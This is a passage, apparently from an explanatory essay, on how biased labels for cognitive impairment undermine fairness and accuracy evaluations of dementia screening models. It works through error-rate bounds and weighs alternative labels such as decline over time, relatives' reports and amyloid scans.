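A researcher can also assume a range of label errors and check which conclusions hold across that range. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for the COMPAS data, which use arrest as a proxy for reoffending. They assumed that enough White defendants had reoffended without arrest to make their reoffending rate equal to that of Black defendants. For most ways of distributing these hidden offences, the gaps in error rates between the groups grew.

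The same approach shows how little we can learn about a clock test from biased labels. Suppose a model flags 30 of the 44 people labelled impaired and 14 of the 56 labelled unimpaired. Its measured sensitivity is 68% and its measured false positive rate is 25%. If 24 of the 44 are really healthy and the other labels are correct, the model flags between 10 and 24 of those healthy people. Its true false positive rate is then between 30% and 48%, and its true sensitivity is between 30% and 100%. Narrower ranges require more assumptions, and *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security.

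### Better labels

Carefully assessing even some of the participants would supply the missing information, but most studies have too few people to do this. To estimate an e of about 30% to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need to examine roughly 80 healthy people with little schooling. The Florida study had only 36 people with little schooling, healthy or not. Even a margin of 10 points would leave the group's true rate of impairment uncertain. If the MMSE detects every impaired person, 44 positive labels out of 100 would mean that 30% of the group is impaired when e is 20%, but only 7% when e is 40%.

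The careful assessment must also be less biased than the label it checks. Decline over time is a promising candidate, because it compares each person with their own earlier scores. If lack of practice lowers someone's score by 3 points at every visit, it doesn't affect the change between visits. A healthy person who scores 24 on the MMSE year after year would count as impaired under the Florida cut-off but not under a rule based on decline.

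Decline may also differ less between groups than single scores do, as Chan and colleagues found for Black and White people with a similar clinical course. The evidence is weaker for schooling, because the least-schooled people in the Medicare study started with low scores, which limited how far their scores could fall. Measuring decline takes years and more than two visits, because MMSE scores vary between sittings even without illness.

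Daily function is closer to what defines dementia, and a relative can report on it without the person taking any test. Jannati and colleagues used a relative's report as one of their labelling criteria. However, only 59 of the roughly 370 people they labelled impaired were classed as having probable mild dementia. Most of the others had MCI, so a label based on function alone would miss them.

Reports of daily function can also be biased. A question about paying bills is of little use for someone who never handled the household's money. Physical disability can also look like dementia. Gianattasio and colleagues found that, among people the survey algorithm classified as not having dementia, those who had trouble with everyday activities were more likely to have a dementia diagnosis in their Medicare records. If disability is more common in one group, labels based on function could overstate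 dementia in that group.

Brain scans and blood tests don't depend on how much practice a person has had with a pencil, but they measure disease in the brain instead of impairment. Among the participants Jannati and colleagues studied, scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, were positive in 36% of those labelled impaired and 23% of those labelled unimpaired. Replacing the labels with scan results would therefore have changed many of the labels. Jannati and colleagues also cite evidence that up to a third of people with a positive marker never develop dementia.

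Markers can introduce group differences too. Cognitive reserve may let people with more schooling function well despite a positive amyloid scan, so labeling people by the scan would count more of that group as impaired even though they seem healthy. Amyloid scans also don't detect damage from high blood pressure or diabetes, which were both more common among Black participants in the NACC data, so they could miss more of the impairment in that group. Ho and colleagues showed that ordinary brain scans don't guarantee equal results either.

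A record of decline, a relative's report and a brain scan are more useful together because they are less likely to be wrong about the same people than three pencil-and-paper tests are. That brings them closer to the independent labels that the error-rate calculation needs. A study could collect all three for a random sample of people in each schooling group, including people who passed the first screen, and use the results to estimate how often the cheaper label is wrong for everyone else.
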